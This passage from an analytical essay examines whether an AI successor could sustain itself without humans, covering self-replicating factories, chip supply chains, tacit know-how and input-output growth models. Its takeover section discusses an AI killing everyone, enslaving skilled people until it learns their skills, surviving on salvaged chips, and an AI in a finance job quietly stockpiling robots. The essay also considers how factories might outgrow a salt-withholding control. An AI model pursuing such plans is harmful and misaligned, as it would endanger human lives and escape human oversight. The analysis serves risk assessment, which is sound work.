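Any measure of closure by mass has this flaw, including the one the NASA team used for materials. If the iron-and-carbon factory dug only 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, it would get all its iron but less than 5 per cent of its carbon. It would still score about 99 per cent if it had everything else, even though it might be unable to make steel.

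It is more useful to know what each missing item would stop, how soon, and whether anything else could replace it. A factory that ran out of paving slabs could probably manage with gravel. One that ran out of chips would have to stop making copies immediately, though the existing factories would keep running until their own chips failed. So a cut in supplies would end reproduction first, and the existing population would then shrink, like the million chips with no replacements. Because chips are light, sending many years' supply in advance would be fairly cheap, but this would only delay the problem, since the factories still couldn't make their own.

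### Ellery's alternative to chips

The NASA team had allowed 7 of the seed's 100 tons for a chip-making plant. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), the space engineer Alex Ellery agrees that a self-reproducing factory needs nearly complete closure, but calls modern chip plants "totally infeasible" as part of one. Such a plant costs around 10 billion dollars and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, which require a large stock of chemicals.

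The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different chips. A plant for making the chips of 1980 would have been much simpler than one for the chips of 2016, let alone those that run AI now. But an artificial successor that runs on advanced chips has to be able to make them to be self-sufficient, and for that task Ellery's objection looks much stronger than the team's 7-ton estimate.

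Ellery's solution is to do without chips. Vacuum tubes, the glass devices that early computers used, need far fewer materials and processes, and a factory could combine them into simple electronic versions of nerve cells. His group built a small robot controlled by just two such artificial neurons, and it steered around obstacles. (The circuit on the robot demonstrated the control method. They had not yet made it from vacuum tubes or printed it.)

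This might be enough for a robot that digs and hauls, but it would not be enough for a successor made of present-day AI models. One advanced AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, whereas Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer that Ellery mentions, had 2,400 tubes. Ellery thinks tubes could perhaps become much smaller, but nobody has shown this. As things stand, his design gets closer to closure by reproducing a simpler machine, so the factory could copy itself but not the hardware the AI needs.

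The hardware that existed when Ellery wrote was far from closure, even leaving the chips aside. RepRap, a 3D printer intended to print copies of itself, could print only its plastic parts. Its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors had to come from elsewhere. Ellery regards the motor as the crucial component, because diggers, pumps, lathes and printers all need one. His group had built several prototypes and printed some of the steel layers for a motor core, but had not printed a complete motor. He still sees no fundamental obstacle, but admits that the details will be very difficult.

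Ellery deliberately makes his lunar factory depend on Earth for salt. The factory would use sodium and chlorine to process materials, and both are scarce on the Moon. People could therefore stop the factories from multiplying out of control by withholding salt. Because the factories would recycle the chemicals, an existing factory would need fresh salt mainly to replace losses, whereas a new one would need its own stock. Withholding salt would therefore stop reproduction much sooner than operation.

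It is unclear how long the control would last. The NASA team included chlorine and sodium compounds among the chemicals its factory would extract from lunar soil. Getting these elements takes a lot of digging, but they are there, so factories that could redesign their own chemistry might eventually stop needing the deliveries.

### Butler's clover and the bee

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise on the danger of machine evolution. Its writer considers the objection that machines do not really reproduce, because people make them do it. He answers that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of that system and argues that people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. He adds that a complicated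 machine is more like a society whose members each have their own ancestry than like a single thing.

Butler's author is right that something can reproduce with help. Machines have multiplied very quickly despite needing people. Freitas and Gilbreath come close to his view when they describe an industrial nation as a kind of growing, self-reproducing organism made up of humans and machines.

But having a reproductive system does not amount to closure. Given soil, water and sunlight, clover and bees together can keep producing clover, but clover alone cannot. If all its pollinators died, the existing plants would live out their normal lives but set almost no seed, and within a few years there would be very little clover. Machines that depended on human chip engineers would be in the same position if the engineers disappeared. So the treatise answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce,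 but does not address whether they could do so without us.

The clover also shows why mass is a poor guide. The pollen a bee brings weighs almost nothing compared with the plant, so clover without bees has nearly 100 per cent closure by mass but produces no offspring.

The comparison is inexact because people do far more for machines than a bee does for clover. A bee does one small job, while people design machines, assemble them, mine their materials and run their factories, and all of that work would have to be replaced. But unlike clover, which cannot make a bee, machines might be able to make a robot that does what a person used to do, and the job would then be inside the system. Whether machines have closure without humans depends on whether they could do this for every job.

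### Copying software and making hardware

Copying an AI model only means copying a file, and Freitas and Zachary pointed out in 1981 that people had already written self-reproducing programs in many programming languages.

In von Neumann's terms, though, a model that copies its own file has done only the copier's job, producing a second description but no second machine. If there are no spare chips, the two copies have to share the existing ones. Freitas and Gilbreath compare the fuse-plugging robot to a virus that infects bacteria. The virus injects its DNA, and the bacterium supplies the equipment and materials to make more viruses. Like the virus, a model that spreads from one data centre to another depends on its hosts' equipment and cannot grow beyond what they supply.

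Copying the lunar factory's instructions would take far less time than building its machinery. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that the complete instructions would take up no more than about a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. A modern computer can copy that in minutes, while the factory would need a year to build the machinery.

Easy copying still makes a difference. Once one robot has learned to repair a pump, every robot with the right body and enough computing power can have the same skill, whereas human engineers have to train each new generation. Copying also protects knowledge from decay, because a file can last for centuries, longer than any disk, if something keeps moving it to new disks.

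That protection covers only what is in the file. A plant's instructions would leave out tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten machine settings that Lee says chip engineers know, so even a perfect copy would carry the same gaps to every new plant.

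## How much of an industrial economy would a self-sufficient successor need?

A self-sufficient successor would need its own source for every part that wears out. No machine, firm or country has that today. Each makes a few things and gets the rest from others, so if anything is self-sufficient, it is the network they form. This is the first argument that interdependence matters more than self-sufficiency.

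### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

The best-known version of the argument is about an ordinary pencil. In the short essay *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958), who founded an American organisation that promotes free markets, has a pencil recount its own ancestry. Read claimed that no single person on Earth knew how to make a pencil, even though American factories made about one and a half billion of them a year.

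The pencil's wood came from cedars in California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), the clay mixed with it from Mississippi, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Loggers need saws and rope, so Read includes the steelworkers and hemp growers, along with the lighthouse keepers who guide the graphite ships and even the people who grow the loggers' coffee. He concludes that millions of people contribute, each supplying a tiny part of the know-how.

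Read wanted to persuade people that governments should leave production to markets. One can accept his account of the pencil without accepting that.

No one can make a pencil alone, partly because no human can know all the trades involved. An AI model that had learned every trade on Read's list might know the whole process, but it would still need a graphite mine, a sawmill and a ship. Greater intelligence could therefore solve the problem of knowledge while leaving most of the need for physical industry in place.

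Robots would shorten the list a little, since they don't need food or housing. But they need motors, batteries and chips, and making a chip takes far more materials, tools and earlier production steps than making a pencil.

Collier's difficulty in separating the industries that serve AI from the rest of the economy is general. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, quoted in Econlib (2024), calls "supply chain" a bad metaphor because production is "more like a tangled web than a chain". The economist Don Boudreaux, quoted in the same article, adds that each kind of input typically goes into countless products, so no clear line separates critical supplies from the rest. He was writing about countries that want to bring production home, but a successor would face the same problem. For example, the main buyers of silicon metal in the United States make aluminium alloys and chemicals, according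 to Schnebele's *Silicon* (2026). A successor that wanted silicon only for chips would have to take over an industry built largely for other customers.

### One chip from quartz to data centre

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz-rich rock. Smelters turn the rock into silicon metal, which chemical plants purify. Other plants then melt the silicon, form it into large ingots and slice them into wafers.

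The crucibles that hold the molten silicon need exceptionally pure quartz, which only a few places are thought to have. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, names the United States as the leading producer. Two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce all of the US output, from quartz that is more than 99.999 per cent pure. China announced large reserves in 2025, but initial tests reached only 99.995 to 99.998 per cent. Both Spruce Pine companies closed as Hurricane Helene approached in September 2024, and a brief scare over chip supplies followed, as the investment firm Konvoy describes in *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina* (2026).

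A chip plant then builds the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light, and etches away the unwanted material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces about eleven times, and each mirror reflects at most 70 per cent of the light that hits it, according to *ASML* in the newsletter Frontier | Winston (2026), so at most about 2 per cent gets through. Slightly worse mirrors would make the machine useless, because at 60 per cent per mirror, less than 0.4 per cent would arrive.

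One German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, supplies all of ASML's optics. ASML says in its *Annual Report 2025* that if Zeiss stopped for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Suppliers provide about 80 per cent of the materials in ASML's products, and many parts have only one source. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees.

EUV gets most of the attention, but other steps are nearly as concentrated. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, gives market shares from around 2021 for many lesser-known tools, including these:

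| Tool or input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Tools that coat wafers with metal electrochemically | Two American firms, 100% |
| Tools that apply the light-sensitive coating for advanced lithography | Two Japanese firms, 96% |
| Tools that heat wafers very rapidly | Three American firms, 90% |
| Tools that align and bond wafers | One Austrian firm, 83% |
| Advanced photomasks, the stencils for circuit patterns | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% |

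*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces the production of ChatGPT from mines to electronic waste and reports that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of AI chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the top AI chips, reported getting tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies. After fabrication, other plants must test the chips and package them in protective housings with electrical connections before the chips can go into a data centre. The data centre also needs memory chips, cooling and a power supply, each with its own suppliers.

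An average chip directly involves 25 countries, and the whole industry involves more than 50, according to a briefing reported in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). The United States has 51 per cent of chip design and 47 per cent of manufacturing equipment, but only 10 per cent of wafer fabrication. China has 24 per cent of fabrication and 30 per cent of packaging and testing, but 6 per cent of design.

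China has tried harder than most countries to close its gaps. Its government has given advanced chipmaking top priority for years, and American export controls have added a strong reason to succeed. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* shows that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching, polishing and deposition between 2019 and 2024, but lithography remains a critical constraint. In June 2026, CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* put Chinese production of logic chips three to five years behind TSMC's and described the country as many years from making globally competitive AI chips on its own.

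China has more than a billion people, plenty of engineers and a functioning industrial economy, but it has not yet managed to copy the network. This is good evidence that copying it is hard. However, China is trying to match the world's best chips at a tolerable price, and a successor might settle for much worse chips if it could make them without help.

### What the workers know

A successor could inherit every machine along this route and still not know how to run them. Lee illustrates this worry with a thought experiment in which the chip workers vanish but their machines and textbooks remain.

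Textbooks might fall short for two reasons. Some know-how is never written down because nobody thinks it worth recording, as when an engineer fixes a fault by changing a setting on one machine. Other know-how is hard to put into words, such as how a part feels when it seats properly. AI Impacts describes much of what chipmakers know as local and illegible, stored in engineers' minds and passed on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy.

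Something like Lee's experiment has already happened on a small scale. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all are still running. But the experienced engineers have been retiring, the electronics are obsolete, and some suppliers no longer support their parts. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to keep the machines running until at least 2035. Its engineers recover old documents, take components apart to learn how they work, and redesign the electronics.

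So people can recover at least some lost know-how. But ASML had working machines to study, colleagues who knew similar models, and suppliers who could make the redesigned parts. In Lee's version, all the colleagues are gone, and so are the suppliers if they count as part of the chip industry.

Cotra's first reply to Lee, that AIs would have learned these jobs in training, assumes that automating them is profitable. Lee questions this because he expects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people largely to handle breakdowns, so replacing them might save wages without making a plant much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity. Collier adds that attempts to bring chipmaking back to the United States keep running short of trained people. Lee agrees that more plants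 would be profitable, but suspects that the real difficulty may be transferring Taiwanese expertise that nobody has written down.

If he is right about that, the reason to automate is stronger, because a trained model can be sent to Arizona as easily as any other file. But the training is also harder, since someone has to get the expertise into the model first. Profit is a weaker reason to automate the obscure parts of the network. A firm might spend heavily on teaching robots to run a lithography machine and never automate the plant that makes the machine's seals.

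Cotra's second reply, that AIs could learn jobs by trial and error, covers those cases. Human engineers learned much of what they know this way. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the light source in the company's first prototype EUV machine, released in 2010, produced one watt. In 2025 the company demonstrated a 1,000-watt source.

Some trials take a long time however quickly an AI thinks. An EUV mirror takes months to make, and the newest kind takes about a year. If learning to make a good one took 20 attempts of six months each, and each attempt depended on the result of the one before, the learning would take ten years. More production lines would help only where attempts could run in parallel, although better simulations and closer study of existing mirrors might reduce the number of attempts. Trial and error is a good way for a robot to learn to change a pump, but for the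 hardest steps it works only if the existing equipment lasts until the learning is finished.

### Killing the people who run the network

AI Impacts made its argument about an AI dooming itself in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who had compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. An AI that took over that way in a world like today's would immediately lose the grid crews and the chip engineers' know-how.

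AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work everything out, but considers killing everyone before it had done so an unacceptable gamble. An AI could avoid the gamble by persuading or enslaving the people with the relevant skills until it had learned those skills. But it would need experts scattered around the world to cooperate, which would be harder to achieve than getting cooperation from a small group it had chosen.

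The argument also assumes the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts thinks an AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone, though it notes that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI willing to do the same would have no reason to spare humans because it depended on them to keep running.

The most direct reply develops the idea of living on solar power and scrap. In this scenario, everyone has died, and an AI with the abilities of a great scientist is running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and each robot built from scrap lets the copies do more physical work. If the number of robots doubled every six months, two would become a million in about nine and a half years.

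Solar panels can work for 30 years. Chips might also last for decades, since the copies would have good reason to keep them clean and run them well below their rated temperature. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years would then describe how long chips last in present-day use rather than a hard limit. The robots would eventually have to make their own chips, but they would have time to learn and an enormous stock of parts and machines to practise on.

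This is a strong reply to the claim that the AI would be certain to die, but it depends on some large assumptions. The AI has to fit on a chip that robots can salvage and power from one or two solar panels. If it needs a whole data centre, it needs a lot of power from the first day and faces the grid problem again. The robots have to be good enough to open, diagnose and repair a machine. A six-month doubling time would also be hard to keep up, because the robots would use the easiest scrap first.

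Every chip and panel that the robots salvage was made by the industrial network that the AI has just destroyed. The scenario therefore shows how an AI might survive without suppliers for long enough to build new ones, and the AI would be self-sufficient only once it had built them. It might not have to start from so little. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested considering a job that AIs might soon hold, such as chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what a person in that job could do to help an AI keep running without humans. Such a person could order spare parts, solar panels and robots for years without alarming anybody.

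### How small could the network be?

Today's chip industry is a poor guide to the smallest one that would work, because firms choose suppliers to save money, not to keep the network small. ASML says that a second supplier for many EUV parts would be economically impractical, but that doesn't make it impossible. Goodin notes that manufactured quartz crystal could replace natural high-purity quartz but is rarely used because of its price. In 2025 it cost about 200 dollars a kilogram, while the most expensive natural quartz cost about 12. A successor that had lost access to Spruce Pine's quartz might simply use the extra energy and labour needed to manufacture its own.

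A successor that used older chips would avoid some of the hardest manufacturing steps. Machines like the PAS 5500 make chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML says that about two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones still come from them. Both ASML and Nikon also make an intermediate generation of machines that uses deep ultraviolet light, and China's leading chip manufacturer reportedly used such machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei phones.

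A successor could also draw circuits directly with a beam of electrons, which needs no photomask. Lin describes such machines as useful for prototypes but too slow for mass production. ASML's current mainstream EUV machine can process 220 wafers an hour. If an electron-beam machine took ten hours per wafer, matching that rate would take 2,200 machines. No company would choose that, but a successor with plenty of land and robots might, if each machine were much simpler to build than an EUV machine.

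If the AIs made simpler chips, they would need more of them, since they have to run on whatever chips they make. Suppose one AI worker needs ten present-day chips and each lasts six years. The population then has to produce about 1.7 chips a year per worker. If the simpler chips did a thousandth as much work each, the same worker would need 10,000 of them, or about 1,700 new chips a year. The population would also need many more buildings and probably far more electricity. A simpler factory might therefore have to be much larger, and below some level of chip performance the AIs could not make chips fast enough to keep themselves running.

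Dropping products would help too. A successor could do without clothes, restaurants and most of medicine, and could use one kind of motor where people use hundreds. But because of the shared inputs that Boudreaux describes, it would still need some products with no obvious connection to AI, such as some kind of lubricant, glass and rope.

A successor could use stockpiles to postpone making the rest. Chipmaking equipment lasts a long time. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, though people service and refurbish them. A successor might therefore rarely need to make lithography machines, although it would need a constant supply of chemicals and wafers. If it stored enough mirrors, it could go years without making any, but it would have to learn how before they ran out.

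### Counting people

Estimates of how many people an advanced society needs are rough and don't all measure the same thing, so Cotra and Lee's agreement on tens of millions probably means little. Cotra is referring to the people, including experts, who sustain the present AI population, whereas Lee is referring to the bodies that a future AI-run society would direct. Elsewhere in the conversation, Lee says he doesn't know whether the answer is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

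The number of people needed to run an industrial economy would not translate directly into a number of robots. Human workers need food, houses, doctors and schools, and the people who provide those need them too. A human society also has to train someone for every rare skill, even if the work takes only a few days a year. If 10,000 rare jobs each take 100 hours a year and each needs its own specialist, they require 10,000 people. Two hundred robots could do the same work if they shared copied skills and each worked 5,000 hours a year.

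Lee's mine in Chile shows that this leaves out location. If the 10,000 jobs are in 1,000 different places and can't wait for a robot to travel, the successor needs at least 1,000 robots. It could need far fewer if it put its industry in one place, but it would still have to mine ores where they occur.

China has far more people than either guess and still buys essential equipment abroad, so a large population isn't enough by itself. Taiwan, with about 23 million people, makes most of the world's AI chips using machines from elsewhere. What a society can make depends heavily on which skills and machines it has, so there may be no single minimum population.

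### Factories the size of a cell

All of this assumes that a successor would keep using mines, furnaces and chip plants, but living things need much less. The cedar in Read's pencil is the only ingredient that nobody has to assemble. It grows from soil, water, air and sunlight, and its seeds can grow into more cedars without a worldwide network of suppliers.

Cotra thinks AIs might develop the microscopic self-copying machines she imagines before robots get good enough. In her scenario, AIs far more intelligent than people do this by directing humans and robots in laboratory work. Lee points out that ordinary manufacturing produces nothing that heals like a cut finger, so matching the human body might take an entirely different kind of technology. He accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find one, but thinks it could take decades.

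Brains show that living tissue can compute, so a successor might in principle grow its computers in vats from sugar and other common materials. This is speculation, since nobody has grown a device that could run a present-day AI model, and a self-copying cell is a long way from a machine that can both copy itself and think. The research would also depend on ordinary laboratories, which rely on the existing industrial network. Creating a compact successor might therefore take most of an industrial economy, even if the successor then needed almost no outside suppliers.

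### Whether the network has to include people

Unless something like that works, a self-sufficient successor would have to include much of an industrial economy, probably spread over many places. That doesn't mean it would need humans. Read's contributors depended on one another, and all of them were human because in 1958 only humans could do the work. If machines took over the jobs one at a time, the mine would still need the sawmaker and the ship would still need the lighthouse, but machines would be doing all the work.

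People would not have to stay to coordinate this economy either. Read insists that no "master mind" arranges the making of a pencil, because each contributor works in exchange for things they want. AI-run firms could respond to prices too. If Read is right that nobody could direct so many scattered activities, a single AI would have trouble planning everything, but a population of AIs that trade with one another would have much less trouble.

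The size of the network makes it harder to remove the last humans. Suppose an economy has 10,000 essential jobs, and machines have a 99.9 per cent chance of being able to do each one. If those chances were independent, the probability that machines could do every job would be about 1 in 22,000. A single job they couldn't do would keep some people in the network, perhaps with considerable leverage.

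But the chances are not independent. General-purpose robots could take over many of these jobs together, as Cotra expects, and an AI that couldn't do a job might redesign the product so that nobody had to. Humans would remain necessary only if there were at least one job that machines could neither learn nor eliminate by redesigning the product, and we can't infer from the length of the supply chain whether such a job exists.

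## Could an economy without human workers reproduce itself?

Machines that could do every job might still be unable to keep an economy going. The robots and computers that replaced human workers would need metal, power and chips, and making those would take more robots and computers. If the whole system used up more than it made, it would run down, however skilled the machines were. Economists can check for this with a method they developed for economies with human workers.

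### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. It shows, for example, the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

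The US government surveys businesses every five years to produce a new set of input-output tables, and the latest covers 2017. The entries are in dollars, but dividing each industry's purchases by its output gives something like a recipe, with the amount of every input that goes into one unit of the product.

### When an economy makes more than it uses up

Imagine an economy with only two goods, machines and energy, and no people. "Machines" includes the robots and computers that do the work, so the recipes already cover labour. Making one machine uses up 0.2 machines and 0.4 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.3 machines and 0.1 units of energy. Written as a matrix, with the recipe for machines in the first column and the recipe for energy in the second, this is

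$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.3\\ 0.4 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

To make 100 machines and 100 units of energy, the economy uses up 50 machines (20 + 30) and 50 units of energy (40 + 10). It gets back twice what it put in, so if it reinvests everything, it doubles each period.

The ratio of what goes in to what comes out, here 0.5, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some mix of goods $x$ satisfies $Ax=\lambda x$, so making the mix uses up $\lambda$ times that mix. If the largest eigenvalue is below one, the economy makes more than it uses and can grow. At exactly one it can only replace what it uses, and above one it shrinks.

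Now suppose the recipes are worse. Making a machine takes 0.6 machines and 0.9 units of energy, and making a unit of energy takes 0.6 machines and 0.3 units of energy. Making 100 of each now uses up 120 of each. The largest eigenvalue is 1.2, so the economy shrinks by a sixth every period. Checking each industry separately would miss this problem, because each uses up less than one unit of its own product per unit made. The shortfall appears only when we also count the energy needed to make machines and the machines needed to make energy.

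Von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing machine, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. The economy reaches that rate only with the right mix of goods, which in the first example is equal numbers of machines and units of energy. An economy that began with plenty of machines and little energy would have to correct the energy shortage before it could double steadily.

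Real equipment lasts for years, so the full calculation separates materials from equipment:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ is the yearly output of each industry, $Ax$ is the material that production uses up, and $Dx$ is the equipment that replaces what wears out. $B$ gives the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so $gBx$ is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate $g$. No output goes to households.

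Suppose an economy makes a single good, and a dollar of yearly output takes 50 cents of materials and 80 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. Materials and wear take 58 cents, leaving 42 cents for new equipment. Dividing 0.42 by 0.80 gives a growth rate of about 0.53 a year, which means doubling roughly every 16 months. The economy can sustain itself because the largest eigenvalue of $A + D$, here 0.58, is below one.

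### One input that nobody can make

In the earlier example, the economy doubles every period. If each new machine also takes a hundredth of a chip, and making a chip takes one machine, growth falls only from 100 per cent a period to about 96 per cent. The economy could still sustain itself if a chip took as many as 66 machines. But if nothing in the economy can make a chip, machine production ends when the chips run out.

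A shortage could take a while to appear. Starting with 100 machines, 100 units of energy and a store of 10,000 chips, the economy would double in each of the first twelve periods and run short of chips in the thirteenth. Until then, its growth would look healthy. If the table left chips out, its largest eigenvalue would be 0.5 throughout, which is the correct value for an economy that doesn't need chips.

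An input's share of costs shows how much the economy would slow down if the input became more expensive, but not what would happen if it became unavailable.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He took recipes for 398 industries from the 2017 tables, combined them with government data on equipment and how fast it wears out, and added two industries to supply robots and computing. He assumed full automation but no other new technology.

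In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000, works nearly around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. He relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second would match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Each industry has to pay for robots and computing in proportion to what it now spends on labour.

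The figures below are for plants that run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
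| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The costs of robots and computing have little effect on growth because they are a small part of output. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent, while construction and machinery together account for more than a third. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and nothing else slows growth, the economy still doubles in a year and a half. A tenfold increase doesn't cover all the uncertainty, though, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of ten thousand.

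Delays affect growth more, because resources tied up in a half-built factory produce nothing. The table is based on an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and longer waits would slow growth further. An economy that would otherwise double in about ten months would take about 17 months if everything it built took a year to come into use.

Binder estimates that declining metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Oil is a bigger constraint, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what remains. If the economy switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, it would double in about a year and a half, not counting delays. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

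The speed of growth hardly matters for self-sufficiency, because even an economy that doubled once a century would make more than it used up. Binder's growth rates are well above zero, and even if mines and oil wells needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy would double about every four years. This is good evidence that robots and computers would produce at least as much as they consumed, provided they could do all the work. The calculation also fits the removal test in one respect, because in its basic form no output goes to people.

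### Better methods, but a slow start

Binder thinks a yearly doubling is probably too slow an estimate, because American factories use methods suited to human workers at human wages. Later in the series, he lets the methods change but allows only technology that exists now or existed in the past. Automated firms could drop their offices and payroll departments. They could run the average plant more like the best ones, and build cheap equipment that wears out early, since a machine's later years matter little in a fast-growing economy.

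Firms could also go back to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Using such methods would be worthwhile if, as he estimates, a robot worker cost about 8 per cent of a present-day wage. Combining such changes, he gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the changes rest on rough guesses about how cheaply firms could build equipment or how readily they could replace it with labour. He is most confident about dropping what only humans need, which by itself gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

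These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy lacks that mix because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. Binder estimates that once full automation became possible, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks more people might work in factories early in the boom than before it.

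If humans disappeared during those first years, the machines might have every skill they needed and still fail Cotra's test for lack of robots.

### Directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how physical production might grow in three stages. It defines an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

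At first, humans would still do the manual work. AI would watch them through cameras and microphones, advise each of them as they worked, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers might become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs might bring a further doubling. They put the total increase at about tenfold.

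So the economy might grow tenfold without becoming any less dependent on people. People would still handle every product, as in the society Lee imagines. Growth in this stage would be poor evidence of material independence, no matter how little thinking the workers still did.

Robots would then take over the physical work, job by job, until automated factories could make everything they needed. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. One of their methods compares the value of American manufacturing's physical capital with its yearly output, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this because AI could manage factories better and run them at night. Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting this method.

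In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things, and their numbers might double in days or weeks. This estimate is based on an analogy with animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The analogy is weaker if the machines need computer chips, because animals grow their brains without having to build a chip plant.

Material independence would arrive only when robots finished taking over the jobs in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that one kind of equipment might improve more slowly than the rest, and that growth would slow if nothing could replace that equipment.

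### What full automation assumes

Economists who build more abstract models reach much the same result. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case in which machines can replace workers perfectly:

$$Y = AK + BL$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of human workers, and $A$ and $B$ are output per machine and per worker. (This $A$ is a single number, unlike the matrix above.) Without workers, output is $AK$. If enough of that output goes into building new machines to more than replace those that wear out, the number of machines grows exponentially even if the technology never improves.

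At present, machines and workers are complements, so if machines are added without workers, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would speed up dramatically if AI made machines close substitutes for workers. They don't estimate how likely this is.

Binder's calculation depends on the same condition. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder largely accepts it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that this prediction may be correct.

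The condition may be less demanding than it sounds. Binder points out that the machine economy needs construction, machining and assembly, but not doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A successor without humans wouldn't need those jobs either. Trammell and Korinek argue that humans have a limited set of mental and physical capabilities. Machines that matched them all could do any new kind of work that people invented.

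Binder also replies to people who expect slow adoption or regulation to prevent the explosion. He thinks slow adoption would delay it by a few years at most, and that regulation would push the factories into places that allowed them, because some government would always be tempted by the profits. Even if he is right about when firms would use the machines, material independence also depends on whether the machines could do every necessary job.

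### Imports and broad industries

Each of the four hundred industries covers many products. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for example, would be grouped with other kinds of industrial machinery.

Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, with no foreign trade, but the recipes come from an economy that trades. An American chip plant may buy a lithography machine from the Netherlands, and the data record only the dollar value of the plant's machinery. The calculation then assumes that American industry could make equipment of the same value with its usual methods. Binder leaves out any input that no American industry makes, because he keeps only categories of goods that the country produces.

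His own international comparison shows the problem. He used coarser data, with 45 industries, to calculate growth rates for 18 wealthy countries, again assuming free labour and no trade. He found that the US economy would double in 1.3 years and New Zealand's in 1.1. But New Zealand has no advanced chip industry, and cutting it off from the rest of the world would not make it grow faster than the United States. The comparison does support his narrower conclusion that industrial countries have broadly similar recipes.

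The import problem would disappear if the successor took over all the world's industry, since the world imports nothing. But the successor could still lack a skill, and the tables would not show this because they record what the chip industry buys and sells, not its engineers' tacit knowledge.

### Whether chip equipment could keep up

A reader of the series suggested that making advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. The industry is extremely complex and its equipment is slow to build, so even enormous spending might not expand it quickly. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold everything else back, and that the industry could make up for long waits by starting more production at once. He admitted he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the data might hide the problem by including chipmaking in a broader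 industry.

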